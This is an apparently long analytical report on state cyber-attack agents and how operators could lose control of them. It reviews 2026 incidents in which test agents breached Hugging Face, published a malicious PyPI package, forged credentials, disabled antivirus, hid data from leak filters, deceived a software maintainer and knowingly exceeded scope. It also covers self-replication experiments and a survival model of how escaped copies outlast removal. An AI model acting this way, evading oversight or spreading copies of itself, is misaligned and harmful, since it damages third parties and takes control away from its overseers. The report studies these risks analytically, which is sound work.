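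Before 92% of its harmful answers, however, the model with rules argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the other version. In one case it dismissed a makeshift knife as "just a small weapon". State A would want its agent to have rules too, such as a list of permitted targets. If training rewards the agent for breaking some of its rules, it may learn to explain away the rest, although Khursheed and colleagues did not test that.

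### Whether offensive cyber training has this effect

Some researchers have fine-tuned models on offensive cyber material, but their results don't show whether a model turns harmful without any prompting. *CyberLLMInstruct* found that such training left models easier to manipulate with hidden instructions. It used nearly 55,000 examples, about a third of them on malware and a quarter on phishing and similar deception. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) followed this up with a wider study of the loss of safety, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*.

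The insecure-code result does not carry over directly to attack tools, because the assistant's relationship to the user is different. Betley's assistant worked against its user, whereas State A's assistant would do what its user asked and harm someone else. The classroom control doesn't match either, because its user was honest and nobody was harmed.

The closest evidence comes from models trained to comply with every request, however harmful. *(Mis)generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* (2026) examined several existing models of this type. One, Jinx, recommended crimes and wished for world domination. A compliant version of Claude Sonnet 4 did far less of this. It mostly wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better, which would make it a poor choice for an operation that depends on restrictions.

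The researchers did not know how those models had been trained, so they also trained three of their own. Training on examples of compliance with harmful requests produced some misalignment, while the same amount of harmless data produced no serious misalignment. Training a model to do harm that is openly requested can therefore misalign it. When the researchers also taught the models a consistent character, defined by a written constitution, misalignment fell and the models remained compliant. One reader who had run similar experiments replied that answers written as plain instructions caused much less misalignment than eager or openly obedient ones. This is mildly reassuring for State A, because records of commands typed into a network are about as plain as training data can be.

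*Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute*, a post from March 2026, tried to test state uses more directly by training a small model on three sets of 3,000 examples. Examples that strongly undermined privacy raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.25% to 11.25%. Milder privacy examples and examples of rash independent action caused no increase. The post concludes that training for mass surveillance could cause emergent misalignment. But the examples were largely bad advice to users, such as not to turn on two-factor authentication, so they are closer to Betley's examples of betraying users than to a government's surveillance orders.

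| Training data | Does the user know? | Who gets hurt? | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code without warning | No | The user | About 20% of answers in GPT-4o, none in many other models |
| The same code, requested for a class | Yes | Nobody | Near zero, but 7.1% in GPT-4.1 with wording like the training data |
| Harmful help, openly requested | Yes | Usually others | Some, depending on the model and the style of the answers |
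| Real intrusions ordered by a state | Yes | The target | No published test found |

Based on the third row, State A should probably expect a modest effect that varies with the model and is easy to miss. The evidence is indirect, and a proper experiment could show that this expectation is wrong.

Such an experiment would start with one set of intrusion records and change only the request that comes before them. In one version, the owner of the network has hired the assistant to test its defences. In another, a state orders an attack on an owner who has not agreed to it. In a third, the user asks for routine maintenance and the assistant breaks into the network without saying so. A fourth dataset, covering repairs to the same systems, would show the effect of ordinary cyber training. Researchers would need to train several capable models on each version, more than once, because results differ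 so much between models and runs.

The researchers would then give each model everyday questions and a long simulated operation in which the easiest route runs through a supplier outside its permitted targets. They would need to run each test both with and without the wording used in training. If training on the state's orders produced no more scope violations than training on the hired test, authorisation would seem to protect the model even when there is a real victim. If it produced as many as training on the secret break-ins, authorisation would offer State A little protection. If all three hacking versions did equally badly, and worse than the version trained on repair work, the cause would be the hacking itself, however the operator described it.

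## How agents exceed their task: evidence from the 2026 incidents

State A's agent could attack the port's supplier even if nobody had trained it on anything harmful. In an experiment by the AI security firm Irregular, agents doing ordinary office work attacked systems without being asked to.

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a simulated company whose agents ran on standard commercial models. Two agents had to fetch a document from the company's wiki, but they did not have access. The lead agent would not accept this as a reason to fail, so its assistant forged an administrator's credentials to get the document. Another agent, on a backup server, had to download a file that turned out to be malware. When the antivirus program blocked the file, the agent found an administrator's password and switched the program off. Two other agents, drafting a social media post, hid a password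 in the text so that the company's leak filter would miss it.

The last case is weaker evidence than the others because a malicious user had asked for the password to appear in the post. But the user had not asked the agents to evade the filter, and one agent persuaded the other to drop its objections by claiming that management had approved.

The agents' instructions didn't mention hacking but encouraged them to find a way past errors. Irregular calls this standard practice because it gets more tasks finished. The firm says only that the agents took offensive actions in "a meaningful fraction of runs", so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

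Instructions usually leave most limits unstated, because a human employee would know them. Most employees stop when a system denies them access, but security researchers look for a way in, and the models have learned a great deal from them. The limits are even harder for State A's agent to recognise. Its job is to get past the port's defences, so it can't treat denied access as a sign to stop, and the supplier's defences, which are off limits, look much the same from outside.

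In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted against real third parties during hacking tests. The testers had switched off the filters against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret piece of data, known as a flag. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw in the program. The agents were supposed to work separately, in enclosures without open internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released to the public.

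Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how these impossible tasks led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

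Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and discovered one another while doing so. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring system to check how each agent had found its flag. So hundreds of them began researching how to deceive that check. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which they hoped held information about it. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat.

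OpenAI used a score to measure whether its models could exploit a given flaw. When a task was impossible, an agent could raise the score only by doing something OpenAI did not want. State A would have the same problem if it rewarded its agent for stopping the port's software no matter how it did so.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a cloud company customer's application as a base and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. Neither owner was connected to the test or to Hugging Face.

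Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems led it to credentials that Hugging Face recognised. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue.

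### What METR and Redwood found about motive

The agents mostly wanted to learn about the scoring system. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found this motive in 97 of them. Many had other motives too: 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

Agents often identified Hugging Face as off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

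A few agents had scruples, but these rarely limited what they did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

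The inquiry had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could redact the report. They couldn't run the main model themselves. Their remit excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but says it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

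The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, many of them millions of words long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The figures on the agents' motives depend on its classifications, which the investigators had no time to check carefully. The quotations are better evidence that some agents knowingly exceeded what they were allowed to do, but they don't show how many did.

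### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside organisations. It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

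All four cases occurred in exercises built by Irregular, the firm that ran the office experiment. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a flag. Its instructions did not say which systems it was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into its target, which belonged to a fictional company, and looked for anything else the company owned. It found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. The model could see that this company was real, but assumed it was taking part in the exercise because its systems could be reached from the exercise network. The same mistake occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

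An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times. During the same run, it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It broke into an outside system, but stopped after recognising a real company's name. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped.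 Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might never stop.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It was trying to get its fictional target to install the package, but fifteen outside machines installed it instead. They probably all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for threats. One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

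### Whether Mythos believed it was in a simulation

Mythos wrote throughout the run that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but the company had changed its view by September.

Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos the results of each action from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, Mythos had clearly described the results as real after only 1% of its actions. The comparison is not exact, because nobody had asked the original Mythos whether the system was real, and it often didn't say. But after 72% of its actions it described the results as part of the simulation, which is hard to explain if it was weighing the evidence fairly.

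The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the systems were real, Mythos acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had reasoned towards the answer that let it continue and had been reckless about the possible harm.

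Clear instructions did help. When the researchers told Mythos explicitly that one of the systems was live on the public internet, it stopped trying to publish the package through that route. When they reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

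The other models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. This fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, since Opus had already identified it as real. The internal research model abandoned its task every time when the instructions let it give up without penalty and it had only just lost its target. If it had already started reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40% of replays.

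### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI is a government body, so the operator in its test was part of a state, although it was measuring the models' abilities and not attacking anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's own cases, AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools. AISI did not tell them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

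AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of the runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. The 19 actions are not all separate incidents, because many were part of one long effort by a single Mythos agent.

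That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. One agent left public messages with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

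The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they stopped every run within an hour. They found it through general security monitoring, because the test itself was not monitored.

Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. AISI thinks this only partly explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

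The software developer Simon Willison described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). State A could similarly say that it attacked the hospitals in State C by accident. However, AISI disclosed what had happened and contacted the people affected, which a cyber command on a secret operation would be reluctant to do.

### Whether the agents had gone rogue

Reports of these incidents often said that the agents had gone rogue. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the OpenAI incident, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

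A more serious objection is that the agents did what their training had rewarded, in enclosures that their operators had built badly. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face break-in more a story about containment than about an attacker. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In both companies' cases, the agents had a reason to look elsewhere because their target was unreachable or had disappeared.

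There is also good evidence that training mattered. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models in it, and none of them attacked. Researchers had trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tests, and that version attacked in 38% of runs.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't finish. An agent that is rewarded for persistence and not trained on such tasks can be expected to keep trying when it can't finish. Staff found the version without this training more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake.

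The opposing view is that poor containment explains how the agents reached outsiders but not why they attacked them. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised the limit and crossed it anyway. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI's agents did not break out of their enclosures, so an escape cannot explain what they did. AISI's agents had a legitimate use for the internet, and most runs stayed within it. Mythos overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, under the same general conditions, which suggests that the models differed. Some agents reused what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these percentages are only rough.

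Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Training may explain this behaviour too, although it does not look like simple score-seeking. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and many of the agents that took the risk thought they had already lost their own chance of passing.

These views are compatible, because training can produce misalignment. The agents used methods that their operators did not intend and would have rejected, which is enough to call them misaligned. The evidence that they did so knowingly is strongest for OpenAI's agents. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but seems to have assumed it had permission. Mythos had ample reason to know better, although Anthropic found no proof that it was consciously lying. AISI says its own evidence on what the agents believed is mixed.

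Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. The OpenAI agents' projects were enormous, but most were aimed at passing a test. "Rogue" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the agents had adopted purposes of their own.

### What each view predicts for a state operation

If poor containment and unclear instructions are the main problem, State A can prevent most scope violations by preparing better. It could give its agent a list of permitted systems, an acceptable way to give up and a connection that leads only to the port. Anthropic's replays suggest that the first two measures would help considerably. Restricting the connection would help less, because an agent inside the port's network can use any links the port has to its supplier. On this view, violations should be most common when the port's defences hold and the agent has no permitted way to succeed.

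If the agent is willing to cross limits that it understands, better orders will not be enough. ExploitGym's instructions clearly restricted the agents to one flaw, but hundreds of them ignored this and researched how to hide that they had done so. State A's agent might decide that the supplier's software counts as the port's scheduling system, and that its orders therefore allow it to shut the software down. State A could have the harness repeat the list of permitted systems before every step, since Mythos obeyed recent reminders best. But State A would still need something other than the agent's judgement to block actions, and it should expect the agent's explanations to favour carrying on.

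Adding more agents would not necessarily keep the others in check. At OpenAI, the agents shared tools and encouraged one another, and the wider attack continued even though one agent vetoed an email. State A might do better with a single agent, but it would lose most of the speed and scale that make agents attractive.

The choice of model matters on either view. Anthropic tested several models on two kinds of simulated task: a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and ordinary technical work that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its enclosure.

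| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Rates of bad behaviour in the hacking exercise are probably higher than in normal use, because another AI system was trying to provoke it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after correctly saying that their surroundings were fake. Still, the newer models did much better than Mythos 5, so greater ability does not inevitably lead to this behaviour. State A could lose this improvement by altering the model to make it attack.

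### How far the tests apply to a state attack

In some ways, the tests closely resembled a state attack. The operators removed filters that would have interfered with the work, gave the agents hard targets and let them run for hours or days without approving each step. None of these incidents was a state attack, though, and no operator wanted to harm anyone.

A cyber command might take even longer to notice a scope violation. AISI's staff became suspicious because data was leaving a machine in an unusual way. State A expects its agent to send disguised traffic to foreign networks, so it would learn very little from the same alert. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but a hospital might notice only that its schedules were missing.

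The outsiders in the tests were also unusually well equipped to cope. They included a large technology platform, security companies that deliberately install suspicious software, and a maintainer who read the code carefully. The limited damage so far is therefore weak evidence that harm to hospitals would be similarly limited.

Other features of the tests may exaggerate the risk. The Anthropic models' instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, so the models had a reason to doubt that what they saw was real. State A's agent would normally know that its target was real, unless State A had presented the attack as an authorised test to get past the model's refusals.

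AISI saw scope violations in about 8% of its runs, but this rate cannot be used to estimate how often a state's agent would do serious damage. Most of the violations came from one model, and none caused any known harm. A state operation might also use a different model, stricter limits or a much easier target.

The agents in the tests were trying to get a good score, not to gain lasting power. They collected passwords and control over other people's machines because these seemed useful for the task. An agent in a test needs to capture a flag only once and then has no further use for the access. But State A's agent is ordered to keep the port's software down for 72 hours, so it would have a reason to keep any access it gained and to regain it if someone took it away.

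## How a scope violation could become lasting loss of control

Every agent in the 2026 incidents stopped when its run ended or somebody cut it off. This was possible because the models ran on machines their operators controlled. An agent could break into a stranger's database, but it still needed its operator's computers to work out each step.

State A's agent would be equally easy to stop if its model ran only on the cyber command's machines. The hospitals might need days to recover, and any ordinary malware left at the supplier might keep running, but nothing would be planning further attacks. Lasting loss of control requires an agent that no longer depends on anything State A can take away. Such an agent has to run on other people's machines and replace the copies people remove.

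No public account of a state operation describes an agent that copied its own model onto a victim's computers. Researchers have shown parts of the process in laboratories, but the other parts are projections.

### Copying and dispersal

Dubber and Lazar think a misbehaving military agent could become a global danger by copying itself. A single copy in one data centre is as fragile as a single robot weapon, because someone can find the machine and unplug it. Once the agent has copies in many countries, defenders have to find every one. A state might deliberately give an agent this ability, or the agent might work out that copies help it finish its task.

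Dubber and Lazar also describe an agent that splits its model across many machines and stores each piece in several places. If some machines went offline, others would take over their work, and defenders could never be sure they had found the last piece. They think removing such an agent might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They don't estimate how many copies the agent would need for this, so the claim is best read as a worst case.

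Under this argument, an agent that kept attacking State B's port after the two states had settled their dispute would amount to a lasting loss of control if nobody could reach all its copies. The agent would not need to be superintelligent or have ambitions of its own.

### How an operator could lose control

In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a broader analysis by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* considers agents that could do the work of ten experienced hackers over several months without supervision. It describes three ways to lose control of such an agent: misalignment, capture by an adversary, and failures among interacting agents.

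In the paper's example of misalignment, which is similar to the port case, an agent built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.

In a capture, an adversary takes over the agent's command channel or manipulates what it reads and remembers. State B's engineers might find the agent on the port's network, take control of it and turn it against State A. State A could make the channel harder to hijack by having the agent accept only orders signed with a secret key. But this would not protect the agent from a misleading document on the port's network, and if State A lost the key, it could no longer send a stop order.

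Ee and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely misalignment is to arise by itself, but experiments have already shown that adversaries can compromise AI systems. Some of those experiments involved planting hidden triggers during training, which State B could do only if it had access to the model beforehand.

Agents can also cause a failure together even when each one works as designed. Ee and colleagues compare such a failure to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems set off a market crisis faster than people could respond. They imagine several cyber agents attacking overlapping networks and causing outages across allied systems. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had already found one another and cooperated against Hugging Face. But such a chain reaction seems more likely to cause a sudden outage than a lasting one, unless the agents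 also keep one another running.

### Why offensive tools start closer to this condition

Losing control of an agent does not make the loss permanent. Ee and colleagues list what an agent would need to do to sustain itself:

- keep its model running on some set of computers
- coordinate its copies
- obtain computing power and money
- avoid detection and shutdown
- adapt as defenders respond

An agent without an operator has to manage all of this itself, including the parts that people could otherwise handle. To remain a threat, it would also have to keep its harmful aims, which could drift over time, and withstand its developers' attempts to reprogram it or use a kill switch.

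A commercial agent normally runs on a company's servers under a customer's account, and both want it to stop when told. But State A may deliberately give its agent some of the abilities on the list. The agent must be able to work without a command link on an isolated network, and it must survive State B's attempts to remove it if the port is to stay closed for 72 hours. A state that wants to stay hidden also has a reason to let the agent maintain itself even when people could maintain it.

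Automatic retaliation is the extreme case. Dubber and Lazar call an agent built for it a "cyber dead hand" and think it would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. An ordinary agent could be designed to stop whenever it lost contact with its operator, but a dead hand can't have that safeguard because losing contact may be its signal to attack.

Secrecy also makes recovery harder, because State A could not ask cloud providers and victims for help without admitting to the attack. Ee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional incident in 2029. An American intelligence agency gives an agent access to its own weights so that it can practise making backups inside a test enclosure, and the agent escapes. Months later, companies in several countries report an unknown attacker. The agency's analysts recognise the agent's methods but can't tell the public what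 they know.

### A simple model of survival

Whether an escaped agent lasts depends on how fast it copies itself and how fast people remove the copies. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.3 new copies a day, and defenders remove about 20% of existing copies a day. Each copy then survives for about five days on average, while the average number of copies grows by about 10% a day and doubles in about a week.

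While there are only a few copies, luck matters as well, because defenders may remove the first copy before it has made a second. Let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event is a removal with probability d/(b + d), which ends the line, or a copying with probability b/(b + d). After a copying there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

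q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is greater than d, the right one is d/b. Otherwise the copies are certain to die out in the end. If the copies survive or fail independently, a population that starts with n of them dies out with probability

(d/b)^n

With b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the probability of dying out is 0.67 for a single copy but only 0.017 for ten. State A's best chance of ending the problem is therefore in the first few days.

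The longer defenders delay, the longer the agent takes to remove. Ten copies would grow to an average of about 200 in 30 days. If defenders then doubled the removal rate to 0.4, the population would shrink, but the average would take another 53 days to fall to one. So an agent that is certain to die out can still do harm for months.

### Tests of self-copying

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues used a test called RepliBench to assess five leading models on the skills an agent would need to copy itself and persist. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly. According to UK AISI, RepliBench covers the component tasks but not the whole sequence.

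*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told AI agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Opus has no access to its own weights, so it installed a Qwen model instead. If a closed model escaped control this way, the models it installed might be much less capable than the original.

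In a longer test, the small Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next server without human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. But chains often failed. In a separate series of tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

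The servers in these tests were easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no active defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade simulation that extends the results to an unlimited supply of such targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit.

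*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on longer periods. It describes 15 week-long runs of an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. The worm ran an open-weight model on infected machines that were powerful enough to host it, and weaker infected machines sent their queries to those hosts. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached up to seven generations. Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week corresponds to b of about 0.44 if nobody removes any copies.

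Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that the worm also rewrote a built-in list of addresses it was not supposed to attack, without being told to. State A might give its agent a similar list to protect hospitals. Stuxnet could not change the date it was set to stop spreading, but an agent that can edit its own software might remove any limit stored there. State A cannot enforce the limit from outside when the agent is running on a victim's machine.

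In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether an agent could spread without data centres, using cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. No other open-weight model tested could complete the process without its help, so shutting down that server would have stopped the spread. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's projection that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

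The tests by Palisade and Guan measured whether agents can spread when people set them up to do so, not whether they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by 2025, although its measure of the ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. In other experiments, models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that their developers planned to replace them. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control by itself. State A's case falls between deliberate use and spontaneous replication, because it might order its agent to keep spare copies and then lose track of them.

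### Where the model's assumptions fail

The formula (d/b)^n assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. Real copies share a model and much of their software, so a defender who learns to recognise one may be able to find them all. If there is a 30% chance that defenders find and remove every copy this way, the probability that ten copies die out rises from 0.017 to about 0.31. Starting with a hundred copies would barely reduce it. However, Palisade's agents set up each copy somewhat differently, which would make it harder to find the rest after recognising one.

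The copying rate also falls as suitable machines run out. Air and colleagues point out that few servers on the open internet have the processors these models need. An agent could use weaker devices, but they would add little computing power. The botnet Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model but would have no more computing power than about 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor.

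*Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that spread without copying their model weights, which are hard to steal partly because the files are so large. If such an agent relied on a company's model, the company could disable every copy at once, however many there were, by closing the accounts they used, provided it could identify those accounts.

Even when the assumptions hold, defenders can change the removal rate. La Nouvelle Tribune cites figures for Mirai, an earlier botnet that did not use AI. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the owners. If removal happened at a constant rate, d was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and about 0.096 a day without notification.

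Volný reports that the larger model in Anthropic's tests took 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on cheap hardware. If each copy made another as soon as it could, b would be between 0.16 and 0.34. The table shows the probability that the line descended from a single copy would die out at these rates.

| New copies a day (b) | No notification (d = 0.096) | Quarantine (d = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.60 | 1 |
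| 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

At the slower copying rate, the population may establish itself without quarantine but is certain to disappear with it. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they combine measurements of very different systems and because finding new victims would slow the copying further.

### Fragility, size and detection

Dubber and Lazar address the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work for long without people, since large models make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and defenders can feed them false information. They reply that networks are easier to understand than a physical battlefield because computers exchange data in standard formats. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without any ability to adapt.

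The comparison with worms is only partly convincing, since fixed code is more dependable than an agent. The worm that Guan and colleagues built is better evidence. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, but it still reached most of the network because many copies were trying independently. Mistakes by individual copies may therefore do little to slow the population as a whole, though they remain dangerous for third parties.

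Model size is a stronger objection. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte. Dubber and Lazar concede that splitting a model across distant machines would slow it down, but regard this as an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 26 billion parameters, split across 15 cheap television boxes, produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. An agent this slow could still act on an unmonitored network, but it could not keep up with an active defender.

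Moving such large files might also reveal the agent. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed, and that an agent could limit full copies of its model to a few suitable machines. Air and colleagues add that large model files are normal traffic in the AI industry. In their tests, making a new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations typically take about ten days to detect an intrusion.

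But a thief may have to move the data only once, whereas a spreading agent has to move it for every full copy. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each transfer, they would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one in 50. The outcome would then depend on whether that discovery led them to the other copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that Guan's worm is stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, because its makers did not try to hide it. The paper also notes that defenders can still block the worm's spread by isolating machines, dividing networks into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and installing patches.

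### How likely this is with early systems

Ee and colleagues think lasting loss of control is unlikely with the first agents of this kind. Early systems would probably struggle to get enough money and computing power to keep running, and might stop before doing much damage. Even agents that could sustain themselves might end up as the "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that people keep at a stable level through constant effort. Consistent with this view, tests so far have shown agents copying themselves across weakly defended machines for hours or days, but no test has shown an agent surviving for months while people try to remove it.

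How long that will remain true is uncertain. To estimate when highly autonomous cyber agents might become feasible, Ee and colleagues extended two existing trends to find when models would complete half of all tasks that take a person a month. They arrived at late 2028 for software engineering and mid-2030 for hacking, which they call a rough sketch.

The software estimate already looks too late. It starts from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which could complete half of the tasks that take a person about six and a half hours. If that time doubled every seven months, models would reach 16 hours around September 2026. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR finding that Claude Mythos Preview, which existed by May, could work for at least 16 hours. METR was measuring general tasks, so its result is weaker evidence about hacking. But in the British and American tests of July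 2026, the best models came close to completing a simulated attack on a company.

A 50% success rate would be too low for an operation with only one chance, but it might be enough for a spreading agent if nobody notices the failed attempts and other copies can try again.

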